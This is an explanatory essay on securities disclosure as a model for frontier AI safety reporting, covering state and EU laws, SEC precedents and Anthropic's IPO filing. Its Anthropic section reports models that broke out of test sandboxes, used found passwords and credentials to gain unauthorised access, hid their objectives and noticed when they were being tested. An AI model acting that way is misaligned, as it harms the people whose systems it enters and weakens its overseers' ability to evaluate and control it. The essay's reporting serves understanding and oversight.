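# Where the comparison between securities disclosure and frontier AI safety reporting breaks down

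## How investor disclosure and AI safety reporting work

Securities disclosure is the body of law that makes a company publish information about its business and finances when it sells shares to the public. Frontier AI safety reporting is a much newer body of law. It requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to describe how they assess and limit severe risks and to tell a government when something goes badly wrong. California's version has applied since January 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in January 2027. People who work on AI policy often propose securities disclosure as a template for AI safety reporting.

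### Investor disclosure

Two statutes from the Great Depression still provide the main legal basis for investor disclosure in the United States. The Securities Act of 1933 governs the sale of new shares. A company that wants to offer shares to the US public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, usually on Form S-1 if it is listing for the first time. Most of that filing is the prospectus, the document meant for investors, which describes the company's business, its risks and how it will spend the money, and includes audited accounts for recent years. SEC staff read drafts and send back questions, and the company cannot complete a sale until the registration statement takes effect. The SEC polices what the company discloses but leaves buyers to judge whether the shares are a good investment.

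The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and requires companies to keep reporting for as long as their shares trade publicly. A company files an annual report, Form 10-K, within 60 to 90 days of the end of its fiscal year, depending on its size. It also files a short report, Form 8-K, after certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, usually within four business days.

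Whether a company must disclose a fact often depends on whether the fact is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. Because the test is whether a fact matters to an investor's decision, a chemical leak that frightens everyone living near a factory can be immaterial if the factory is a small part of a big company.

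Investors trust these documents because outsiders set the accounting rules and check the results. Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription for $30 million and takes the cash on the first day. The company prepares its own accounts, but it cannot choose how much of the $30 million to count as this year's revenue. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private standard-setter whose rules the SEC recognises, writes the US accounting standards (US GAAP), which require the company to record revenue as it delivers the service, so about $10 million a year. (Foreign companies may use IFRS, the international standards, on conditions that the SEC set in 2007.) An outside auditor then reads the contract, traces the cash to a bank statement, may ask the customer to confirm the terms, and signs an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects. Investors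 can compare the figure with those of rivals who followed the same rule when deciding how much to pay for the shares.

If the company in fact booked the whole $30 million at once, and the share price drops when this comes out, the SEC and investors can both sue. This antifraud liability is strictest at the prospectus stage. Under section 11 of the 1933 Act, the company is liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement even if the mistake was honest, and directors and auditors can generally avoid liability only by showing that they took reasonable care. Elsewhere, under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, investors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

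Auditors sometimes fail, as Arthur Andersen did when it approved the accounts of the energy trader Enron year after year until the company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies. Until then, American auditors had largely policed one another.

### What the AI laws require

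California came first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and then negotiated changes to it. The final version became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaces the original article with a text that follows California's almost line by line. Illinois used much of the same wording for SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported.

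All three states' laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning. They reserve the heavier duties and the main civil penalties for "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer publishes two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, its policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or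 nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework has to cover ten topics, including the developer's capability thresholds and the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one. The developer chooses its own thresholds, but the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty if it breaks its framework.

The other document is the safety report, which developers publish with a particular model. They usually call it a system card, a format SB 53 allows. Every frontier developer has to state basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

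Developers also send the state two kinds of confidential report. Large developers submit regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house, and any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, a narrow category made up mostly of events that kill or injure someone. Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

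Article 55(1) of the European Union's AI Act briefly sets out four duties for the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as evaluating models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and securing the models. Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice that gives the details. CSET says signatories have a presumption of conformity with the Act, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

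The Code's signatories must report much more to the Commission's AI Office than American developers must report to any state. They send the AI Office their safety report, called a "Model Report" in the Code, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report includes every evaluation result relevant to the risks and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples. In an accompanying statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters wrote that they had assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They worried that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would soon cover many others.

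The dates and penalties below come from the current text of each law, as published in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* for California, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and, for EU fines, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*.

| Law | Document | Recipient | Public or confidential | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
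|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework | Anyone, on the developer's website | Public, with redactions | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | $1m per violation |
| | Safety report | Anyone, on the developer's website | Public, with redactions | At or before deployment | $1m per violation |
| | Summary of risks from in-house use | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | $1m per violation |
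| | Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE, from 1 January 2027 | Safety framework and safety report | Anyone, on the developer's website | Public, with redactions | As in California | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| | Summary of risks from in-house use | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Confidential | Every 3 months, or an agreed schedule | $1m, then $3m |
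| | Critical safety incident report | The same office | Confidential | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | $1m, then $3m |
| | Statement of ownership and contacts | The same office | Office publishes a list of filers | Before operating; renewed every 2 years | $1,000 a day |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Safety framework and safety report | Anyone, on the developer's website | Public, with redactions | As in California | $1m, then $3m |
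| | Independent audit report | Anyone; state emergency agency and Attorney General | Public, with redactions | Yearly; within 30 days of receipt | $1m, then $3m |
| | Summary of risks from in-house use | State emergency agency | Confidential | Every 3 months, or an agreed schedule | $1m, then $3m |
| | Critical safety incident report | State emergency agency and Attorney General | Confidential | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | $1m, then $3m |
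| | Statement of ownership and contacts | State emergency agency | Agency publishes a list of filers | Before operating; renewed yearly | $1,000 a day |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice; duties since August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Safety framework | AI Office | Confidential; public summary only where necessary | 5 business days after the developer confirms it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
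| | Safety report | AI Office | Confidential; public summary only where necessary | By market release; up to 15 business days later with an interim report | The same |
| | Serious incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Confidential | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | The same |

The EU deadlines come from the Code, but the fines are for breaches of the Act. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the recent amendments to the Act, the "AI Omnibus", changed none of this, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Illinois law sets no separate start date for safety reports, so they are presumably due in 2027, a year before the frameworks they refer to. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety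 Law* (2026) points out.

The public can read nearly everything a listed company files with the SEC. Under the American AI laws, by contrast, the public gets the policy and the report on each model, but accident reports go to officials, who publish only anonymised totals once a year. In Europe, officials get nearly everything. None of the four jurisdictions requires officials to approve a document before a model goes on sale, though the AI Office can afterwards demand access to the model, order fixes, or ask the developer to withdraw it. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues".

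The penalties differ by more than they appear to in the table. For a developer that has just crossed the $500 million revenue line, California's maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The European ceiling is 3% for any company with turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. There is little scope for private suits. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar them, while California lets only the Attorney General seek its penalties but does not bar private suits as explicitly.

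### Why people reach for the comparison

Both systems start from the fact that a company knows far more about its product than the people who will bear the consequences. In both, legislators chose to require disclosure before they considered requiring companies to get permission.

The AI Disclosures Project, which the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss lead at the Social Science Research Council, has pressed the analogy hardest. O'Reilly set out the core argument in his 2023 essay *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*. Accounting rules grew out of the books that businesses already kept to run themselves, and regulators later made those practices uniform and compulsory. AI developers likewise measure their models all the time for their own purposes, so regulators could begin by requiring them to disclose those measurements and let something like US GAAP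 develop from there. The proposal is attractive because companies already have most of what they would need to disclose. But it assumes that the measurements a developer uses to run its business would also reveal dangers to other people.

Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2024) published *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* before any of the three state laws came out. They proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, others in the industry and civil society, so that developers could manage risks better and officials could write more targeted rules. They intended the reports for people who could act on a warning, rather than for a market that sets a price.

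The state laws resemble securities regulation in some ways. California's legislators declared a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and New York gave responsibility for its law to the department that supervises banks and insurers. All three acts use the word "material" throughout, but none defines it, and they have no equivalent of securities law's "reasonable investor" against whom a court could test it. They also provide that a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to property, so a model that caused a $100 billion fall in the value of its developer's shares would not, for that reason alone, have caused a catastrophe under these laws.

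### Five links and two kinds of gap

Whether the analogy holds is really five questions, one for each link in the chain that makes a company's accounts worth reading.

1. Audience: who reads the documents, and what can they do about what they learn? A worried investor can sell.
2. Standards: who decides what a report must contain and how to measure it?
3. Audit: is there an independent party that examines the company's claims against set criteria, with access to records that the public cannot see, and signs an opinion?
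4. Verification: could anyone, even with full access, establish whether the claim is true?
5. Enforcement: who can punish a false or missing report, and does it hurt?

Whether a competent outside auditor exists and has access is a separate question from whether a claim can be verified, though the two are easily confused. An auditor can trace $10 million of revenue to a contract and a bank statement. It is less clear what an auditor would trace to confirm that a model will not help somebody build a weapon next year.

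A link can fail for two different reasons. Some gaps exist because AI safety reporting is new, and time, money and occasional scandals can close them. A critic in 1935 could have made much the same complaints about investor disclosure that people now make about AI reporting, that it had no settled standard-setter and that its auditors answered to nobody in particular. FASB was created in 1973 and the PCAOB in 2002, 39 and 68 years after the Exchange Act. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months.

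Other differences come from the nature of the risk. A full account of how a model helped with a pathogen may be most useful to someone who wants to cause harm, a danger that publishing revenue doesn't create. Safety reports have to predict what a model will do when strangers use it, while financial accounts mostly record past events. A court can order a company to repay defrauded investors, but it has no comparable remedy for deaths.

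A rough way to tell whether a gap comes from AI reporting being new or from the nature of AI risk is to ask whether it would remain after ninety years of practice, with a trained audit profession and a well-funded regulator. Some cases are hard to classify. Secrecy seems to be part of the risk itself, but bank supervisors have long worked from confidential reports that depositors never see, so institutions can get around some of it. The science of testing models may mature as accounting did. But accountants had a more stable subject, and if models keep changing faster than people can agree on how to measure them, more time would not help much.

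## What US regulators relied on when they accepted foreign companies' accounts

When a regulator accepts documents that a company prepared under another country's rules, it gives up some of its own checks and relies on somebody else's. Lawyers often call this substituted compliance. The SEC took two big steps of this kind for company accounts, with Canadian companies in 1991 and foreign companies that use IFRS in 2007, and published its reasons both times. AI regulators will presumably soon have to decide whether to accept reports prepared under each other's rules, since California, New York, Illinois and the EU all want overlapping reports from the same few developers.

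In 1985 the SEC asked for comment on two ways of handling cross-border share sales. *U.S. Regulation of the International Securities and Derivatives Markets*, a treatise for practising lawyers by Greene, Beller and colleagues, describes both. With a "common prospectus", countries agree on a single set of disclosure requirements. With a "reciprocal prospectus", each country keeps its own requirements and accepts documents that satisfy the other's. The Canadian system was a mixture, though much closer to the reciprocal version.

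### Canada, 1991

The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System took effect on 1 July 1991. One reason for it was that foreign companies often left American shareholders out of their offers to avoid registering with the SEC. A Canadian company that gave existing shareholders the right to buy new shares cheaply might instead give its American shareholders cash, sometimes less than the right was worth, or nothing.

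Under the new system, a Canadian company could file the prospectus it had written for its home regulator, with a cover page, some warnings to investors and a few exhibits added. The SEC wrote in its adopting release (Federal Register, 1991) that the review would be the one "customary in Canada", so Canadian officials would do the reading that SEC staff do when an American company submits a draft S-1. SEC staff would step in only if they had reason to suspect a problem, and most filings would take effect automatically.

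The SEC chose Canada partly because more than 240 of the 463 foreign companies that filed regular reports with it were Canadian. In his *Opening Statement* at the meeting that adopted the rules, SEC chairman Richard Breeden (1991) also pointed to Canada's "strong regulatory tradition" and its highly developed accounting and auditing standards. He thought the two countries' rules differed in detail but shared the purpose of giving investors enough information to make up their own minds. The two countries' regulators had also agreed to exchange information from investigations, and Breeden said the system could not succeed unless that cooperation continued.

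Some of the similarity between the two countries' rules was new. Greene and colleagues point out that Canadian regulators changed several rules during the negotiations. Ontario began to require management to discuss the company's results, as the SEC already did. Canadian regulators also began to require as much disclosure in merger documents as in a prospectus, and the SEC then let companies use those documents to register shares issued in a merger. The SEC held back where the Canadian side did not reciprocate. British Columbia would not let an American trustee act alone for bondholders, so the SEC refused to let a trust company regulated under British Columbia law do so in the United States.

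Although Canadian and US accounting standards still differed, the SEC accepted Canadian accounts as they stood for investment-grade debt, rights offers and many takeovers paid for in shares. For ordinary share offerings it also asked for a reconciliation, a table that converts the company's reported profit to US GAAP. Breeden said this was because investors in shares choose between companies by comparing their earnings, so differences in accounting rules matter more to them than to buyers of safe bonds.

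He wanted the reconciliation requirement to lapse after two years, and the final rules gave it an end date of 1 July 1993. It lasted much longer, and the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) still includes it in a passage last updated in 2008. According to Greene and colleagues, Canada's switch to IFRS for financial years starting in 2011 finally removed the requirement, because by then the SEC accepted IFRS accounts without reconciliation. The SEC therefore trusted Canadian regulators enough to accept the Canadian prospectus, review and auditing standards from the first day, but it kept requiring comparable earnings until Canadian companies could use accounting standards it already accepted.

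The SEC kept some protections. Canadian auditors could follow Canadian auditing standards, but in most cases they had to meet American independence rules from the latest financial year onwards. Canadian companies remained subject to antifraud liability in the United States, and most had to name a US agent to receive legal papers and had to promise to help with SEC inquiries.

The SEC linked the two systems by treating the Canadian disclosure requirements as if it had written them into its own forms. A company that complied in good faith with a Canadian rule, as Canadian regulators interpreted it, had also complied with the American one, even if it left out something an American company had to include. A company that broke the Canadian rule had also broken the American one.

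Canada remains a partner, but the SEC now checks more for itself than it planned to in 1991. Greene and colleagues call the Canadian system an outlier in SEC policy, because the agency afterwards moved towards a single set of requirements for all foreign companies. In 1998 it proposed changes to share offerings that would probably have abolished the system, and Canadian and American groups objected. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, led the SEC to add American requirements to the Canadian documents: executives must certify the reports, and companies must report on their internal controls. The SEC also notes in its manual that its staff can review these filings under the Act like any others, and that the auditors must follow all SEC and PCAOB rules on independence.

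### International accounting standards, 2007

Before 2007, a foreign company that used IFRS also had to reconcile its accounts to US GAAP in its US filings. Suppose a German carmaker reported a profit of €500 million under IFRS in a year when it spent €60 million developing a new engine. Once a project is far enough along, IFRS treats this spending as an asset and spreads the cost over later years, while US GAAP generally deducts it from profit immediately. If we ignore tax and earlier projects, the carmaker's US filing would have shown a profit of €440 million alongside the €500 million.

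The SEC dropped this requirement in December 2007, for financial years ending after 15 November of that year. It gave its reasons in the SEC's *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008), after reading about 125 comment letters. Four of the things it relied on have some counterpart in the AI debate:

- The quality and independence of the standard-setter. The SEC treated the governance, durability and independence of the IASB, the private body that writes IFRS, as significant considerations.
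- Consistent application. SEC staff had published observations on the annual reports of more than 100 foreign companies that used IFRS. They reported problems no more widespread or serious than the ones they found in accounts under US GAAP.
- Audit. Each company has to state "explicitly and unreservedly" that its accounts comply with IFRS as issued by the IASB, and its auditor has to give an opinion that they do. If the auditor qualifies that opinion, the company must go back to reconciling.
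- Cooperation between regulators. Securities regulators from many countries had set up a shared database of their decisions on how to apply IFRS. The SEC and its European counterparts had also agreed to consult each other so that they would not reach conflicting conclusions about the same rules.

The SEC also considered the IASB and FASB's programme to remove the differences between their standards, and whether investors could understand IFRS accounts. It did not insist on any particular amount of agreement between the two sets of standards, and wrote that having a robust process for bringing them together mattered more.

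Only the audit condition binds each company, while the others are judgments about institutions. The SEC relied partly on reforms that had not happened yet when it judged the standard-setter, the IASB. Fewer than 200 companies and organisations funded the IASB's work, many of them voluntarily, and several investors told the SEC that this could compromise the board's independence, or appear to. The SEC answered that the trustees were working on broader funding and that it had just joined regulators in Europe and Japan in a plan to make the IASB more accountable. It thought supporting those efforts would do more good than keeping the reconciliation.

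Opponents, among them the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, thought the SEC was moving too early. Some pointed to companies whose net income still differed substantially between the two standards, and argued that readers would not notice the differences without the reconciliation. They also cited the SEC staff's review of IFRS accounts, which both sides used, as evidence that companies were applying the standards inconsistently. Opponents also worried that the two standard-setters would lose their reason to keep converging. The SEC expected investors' demand for comparable accounts to still give them a reason, and hoped that acceptance would persuade more companies to adopt IFRS.

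Much of the disagreement was about whether the SEC should accept accounts prepared under IFRS only once the standards were finished, or earlier, to help get them finished. The SEC accepted them earlier, when thousands of companies already used IFRS and a profession of auditors could check their accounts. AI safety reports don't yet have a widely used common standard or a profession able to check them, so the SEC's decision is a weaker precedent for accepting safety reports early than it might look.

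The SEC was much stricter about the text of the standards. The European Union had adopted IFRS with one change, which gave banks more freedom in accounting for some of their hedges. Few companies used it, and the European Commission told the SEC that most European companies listed in the United States would have identical accounts under either version. Many commenters asked the SEC to accept the European version. It refused because it wanted a single global set of standards. For two years, it let companies that already used the exception file a reconciliation to the IASB's version instead.

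The SEC had accepted the Canadian regulator's requirements along with that regulator's interpretation of them, but for IFRS it relied on a standard-setter outside any one government. If a government edited the standards, companies that used the edited version lost the benefit. A common standard-setter made acceptance much easier to extend, since the SEC could take accounts from any country whose companies followed the same text and whose auditors would confirm this. The SEC had accepted Canadian accounts in 1991 without a common standard-setter, by choosing a single partner it knew well and asking for a reconciliation to US accounting rules where the numbers mattered most.

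### California's equivalence clause

The nearest provision to these in the AI laws is a short passage in the part of SB 53 that deals with incident reports. CounselStack, a legal research site, reproduces the text. It allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules, on two conditions:

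- It sets standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's.
- It is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

A developer that wants to use a designated federal rule declares this to the Office. It then complies with California's incident-reporting rules to the extent that it complies with the federal ones, until it withdraws the declaration or the Office revokes the designation. The Office must revoke the designation if the two conditions are no longer met.

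One part of this works like the Canadian system. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it also violates California's law, so a large developer could face state penalties. This could matter most for federal guidance, which may not bind anyone by itself but would be legally binding in California on a developer that chose to rely on it there.

The conditions cover less than the SEC's. They concern what the federal document requires and what it is for. They don't address the agency that would receive the reports, including whether it has the staff to read them, enforces its rules or would tell California what it learned. The Office can choose whether to adopt a designation, so it could look into all of this before deciding. But if the agency stopped reading the reports after a designation, the Office would not clearly have a duty to revoke it, because the document would not have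 changed.

California could also end up with less information than it has now, because the federal rule doesn't have to require any report to the state. When the SEC accepted Canadian prospectuses, it and American investors still received every one. If a developer switched to a federal channel, the Office might never see its incident reports. Those incidents would be missing from the Office's yearly anonymised totals, which cover only incidents it has reviewed.

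Deciding what counts as equivalent could also be difficult. A federal rule might require a report within 72 hours but cover only incidents in which somebody dies. Its deadline would be stricter than California's usual 15 days, but its scope would be narrower, since California also counts some injuries. The statute has no method for weighing a faster deadline against a smaller set of incidents. The SEC had an easier job because a reconciliation quantified each difference between two sets of accounts.

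The clause doesn't cover foreign documents, so a developer can't use it to meet California's reporting duty with a European serious-incident report, even if the event is also a critical safety incident in California. Nothing about AI risk obviously requires that limit. The SEC had dealt with Canadian companies for years before it stopped reviewing most of their prospectuses, and it had read many IFRS accounts before it dropped the reconciliation. California's reporting duty is less than a year old. Regulators could gain similar experience with one another's reports fairly quickly, and incident reports are a sensible place to start because, like accounts, they describe past events.

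Safety frameworks and safety reports fall outside the clause, and accepting them across borders would be harder. Reconciling IFRS with US GAAP works because both produce a net income figure. If one developer measures how much a model helps novices in a laboratory and another asks experts to grade the model's written answers, no figure converts one result into the other. Better testing may eventually supply one.

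The Canadian route would avoid that problem, because the SEC relied mainly on other officials having read the documents. But no official has to approve a safety report, so if New York accepted one because the developer had already published it under California's law, New York would mostly be taking the developer's word.

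## Anthropic's prospectus and its safety reports

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, filed a registration statement on Form S-1 with the SEC on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In September and November it also published safety assessments of its models, for readers who may not be investors. Some of the same dangers appear in both the filing and the assessments.

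The risk factors section, where a company lists what could hurt an investment in it, takes up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. SpaceX's took up 38, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) includes a chart that puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. SEC rules call for a short summary once the section passes 15 pages. Some of the length is self-protection, because investors who lose money can't easily claim the company misled them about a danger it spelled out. Lawyers therefore have a reason to include everything, and the length doesn't show how likely the company thinks any of the risks are.

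### Loss of control, described twice

Anthropic warns both audiences about loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it or don't notice. It tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and says this concern exists inside the company too. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes more specific warnings. Claude models write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intended, could damage that work or the training of later models. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". According to *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter,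 2026), the company concedes that it may not notice a sharp acceleration in its own AI development "until after it has occurred".

Many of the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus end with harm to the business. Anthropic tells investors that if models develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, the results could include "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". A prospectus is meant to inform buyers of what could reduce the value of their shares, so a company has to explain how each danger could affect its revenue and reputation, but it doesn't have to trace the consequences any further.

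Anthropic has also described some real events to both audiences. In its prospectus, it discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed somebody's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

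Anthropic had examined the same incidents in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no concealment there either, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The two accounts are compatible, since a model can be reckless while doing exactly the job it was given. But the reason the models discounted the evidence matters more to engineers than to investors, who mostly want to know whether the company faces a scandal.

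The safety report that Anthropic published in November with a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, includes measurements. Testers put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain them, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and the older Mythos 5 in 39%, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Investors had read a general version of this concern in the prospectus a few weeks earlier.

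A business deciding whether to let Claude manage its servers could use the fall from 39% to 3.1%, if it trusts the test. A researcher could try to build a harder test, and in Europe the AI Office could ask for sample outputs. A fund manager would struggle to use the result, because nobody knows how to turn a rate in an artificial sandbox into a change in next year's profit. An official who read only the prospectus would find alarming warnings but little to investigate.

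Reviewers disagreed about how candid the prospectus is. Mills, comparing Anthropic with other companies going public, called its warnings the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who also writes close readings of safety reports, compared the prospectus with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing the danger down, because the prospectus mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice and mostly presents alignment problems as ordinary ones.

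A week after the first filing, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" a definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. This means that Anthropic's AI may soon speed up the company's research enough to trigger extra safety rules, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The public got this safety information from a document for investors. Under California's law, regular summaries of the risks from in-house models go to the state in confidence.

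### What a shareholder can do with a warning

If an analyst learns that a safety problem will delay a new Claude model, they might estimate that the delay will cost Anthropic a tenth of a quarter's revenue, or $1.7 billion based on third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. The analyst then lowers their estimate of what a share is worth, and clients who own shares sell until the price has fallen to match. The lower price makes staff poorer, since many of them own shares, and means the company raises less money the next time it sells some. Anthropic has reason to care about that, since Rijo reports that the company's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, come to about $895 billion.

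The mechanism depends on people reading the documents. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, tested this by measuring how much American companies changed the wording of their regular reports from year to year. Companies that made big changes, including to their risk factors, tended to do worse afterwards, but their share prices barely reacted when the reports came out. Investors were slow to notice information that had been public for months, so the securities system works with a lag even for the ordinary business risks it was built for.

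Shareholders can usually also vote, and can sue if a false statement cost them money, but at Anthropic their vote is weak. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Even if every public shareholder agreed that the company was taking too much risk, they would be outvoted. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that the company warns investors about this too.

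People who don't own shares have other ways to influence the company. Regulators can fine it for breaking the safety laws, the AI Office can order it to fix a model, and legislators can write new laws. The public can complain to them, stop using the product or protest, as people did outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the shares began trading.

### The listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), above the target range of $70 to $78 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*). Trading opened on Nasdaq the next day. The price rose by as much as 34%, to about $111, and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Major US share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day. The underwriters then exercised their option to buy extra shares. When the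 sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic had sold 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), worth $93.5 billion at the offer price.

The 17% first-day gain in the share price doesn't show that investors read the 69,800 words of warnings and decided the danger was small. First-day gains on American offerings have averaged about 19% since 1980, according to the economist Jay Ritter, mostly because underwriters tend to set the offer price below what buyers will pay.

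The share price also reflects everything investors believe about Anthropic, including its growth, computing bills and rivals. It can't be compared with the price of an otherwise identical company that has no chance of causing a catastrophe, because no such company exists. Economists often get around this kind of problem by measuring how a price moves when a single piece of news arrives. That is difficult here because the most striking new safety sentence appeared in the same amendment as a $567 million quarterly operating loss, more than two weeks before the shares had a market price.

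### Why a perfect price would miss most of the harm

Even if investors knew a firm's risks exactly, its share price might not reflect all the harm it could cause, because limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. An imaginary firm worth $1.5 trillion with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm has an expected harm of $100 billion. Its shareholders' expected loss is at most 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. A perfectly informed market would therefore take $15 billion off the firm's value, and the other $85 billion would not affect the share price.

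The size of the harm stops mattering to the price once it exceeds the value of the firm:

| Harm, if it happens | Expected harm at 1% | Most that shareholders can expect to lose | Share of the harm in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $1.5 trillion | $15 billion | $15 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $15 billion | 15% |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $15 billion | 1.5% |

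Investor disclosure could therefore work tolerably well for an accident that costs $100 billion, if courts make the company pay for it. It works worst for the catastrophes that the AI laws mainly address.

The $85 billion of expected harm that shareholders would not bear affects the firm's decisions. Suppose the firm could remove the risk by spending $40 billion on safeguards. This would avoid $100 billion of expected harm to the world, so it would be worthwhile. But a firm run only for its shareholders would refuse, because they would be spending $40 billion to avoid an expected loss of $15 billion.

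The effect on the share price would also be very hard to detect. A 1% discount on a $97 share is 97 cents, while Anthropic's price moved about $14 between its first-day high and its close.

Even the 15% is a maximum, because it assumes that the catastrophe wipes out the firm, which may not happen if nobody can trace the harm to its model. Insurers sometimes make up for missing price signals by charging a premium and asking hard questions before they cover a firm. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover an AI catastrophe. There is no price signal for human extinction, because an investor who fears that AI will kill everyone gains nothing by selling Anthropic and buying government bonds.

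Other industries have the same problem. Many bank shareholders lost everything in the 2008 financial crisis, and the damage to everyone else was far larger. Governments responded mainly with stricter capital requirements and closer supervision, and relied less on disclosure. Another ninety years of practice with AI reports would not close the gap, because it comes from the size of the possible harm.

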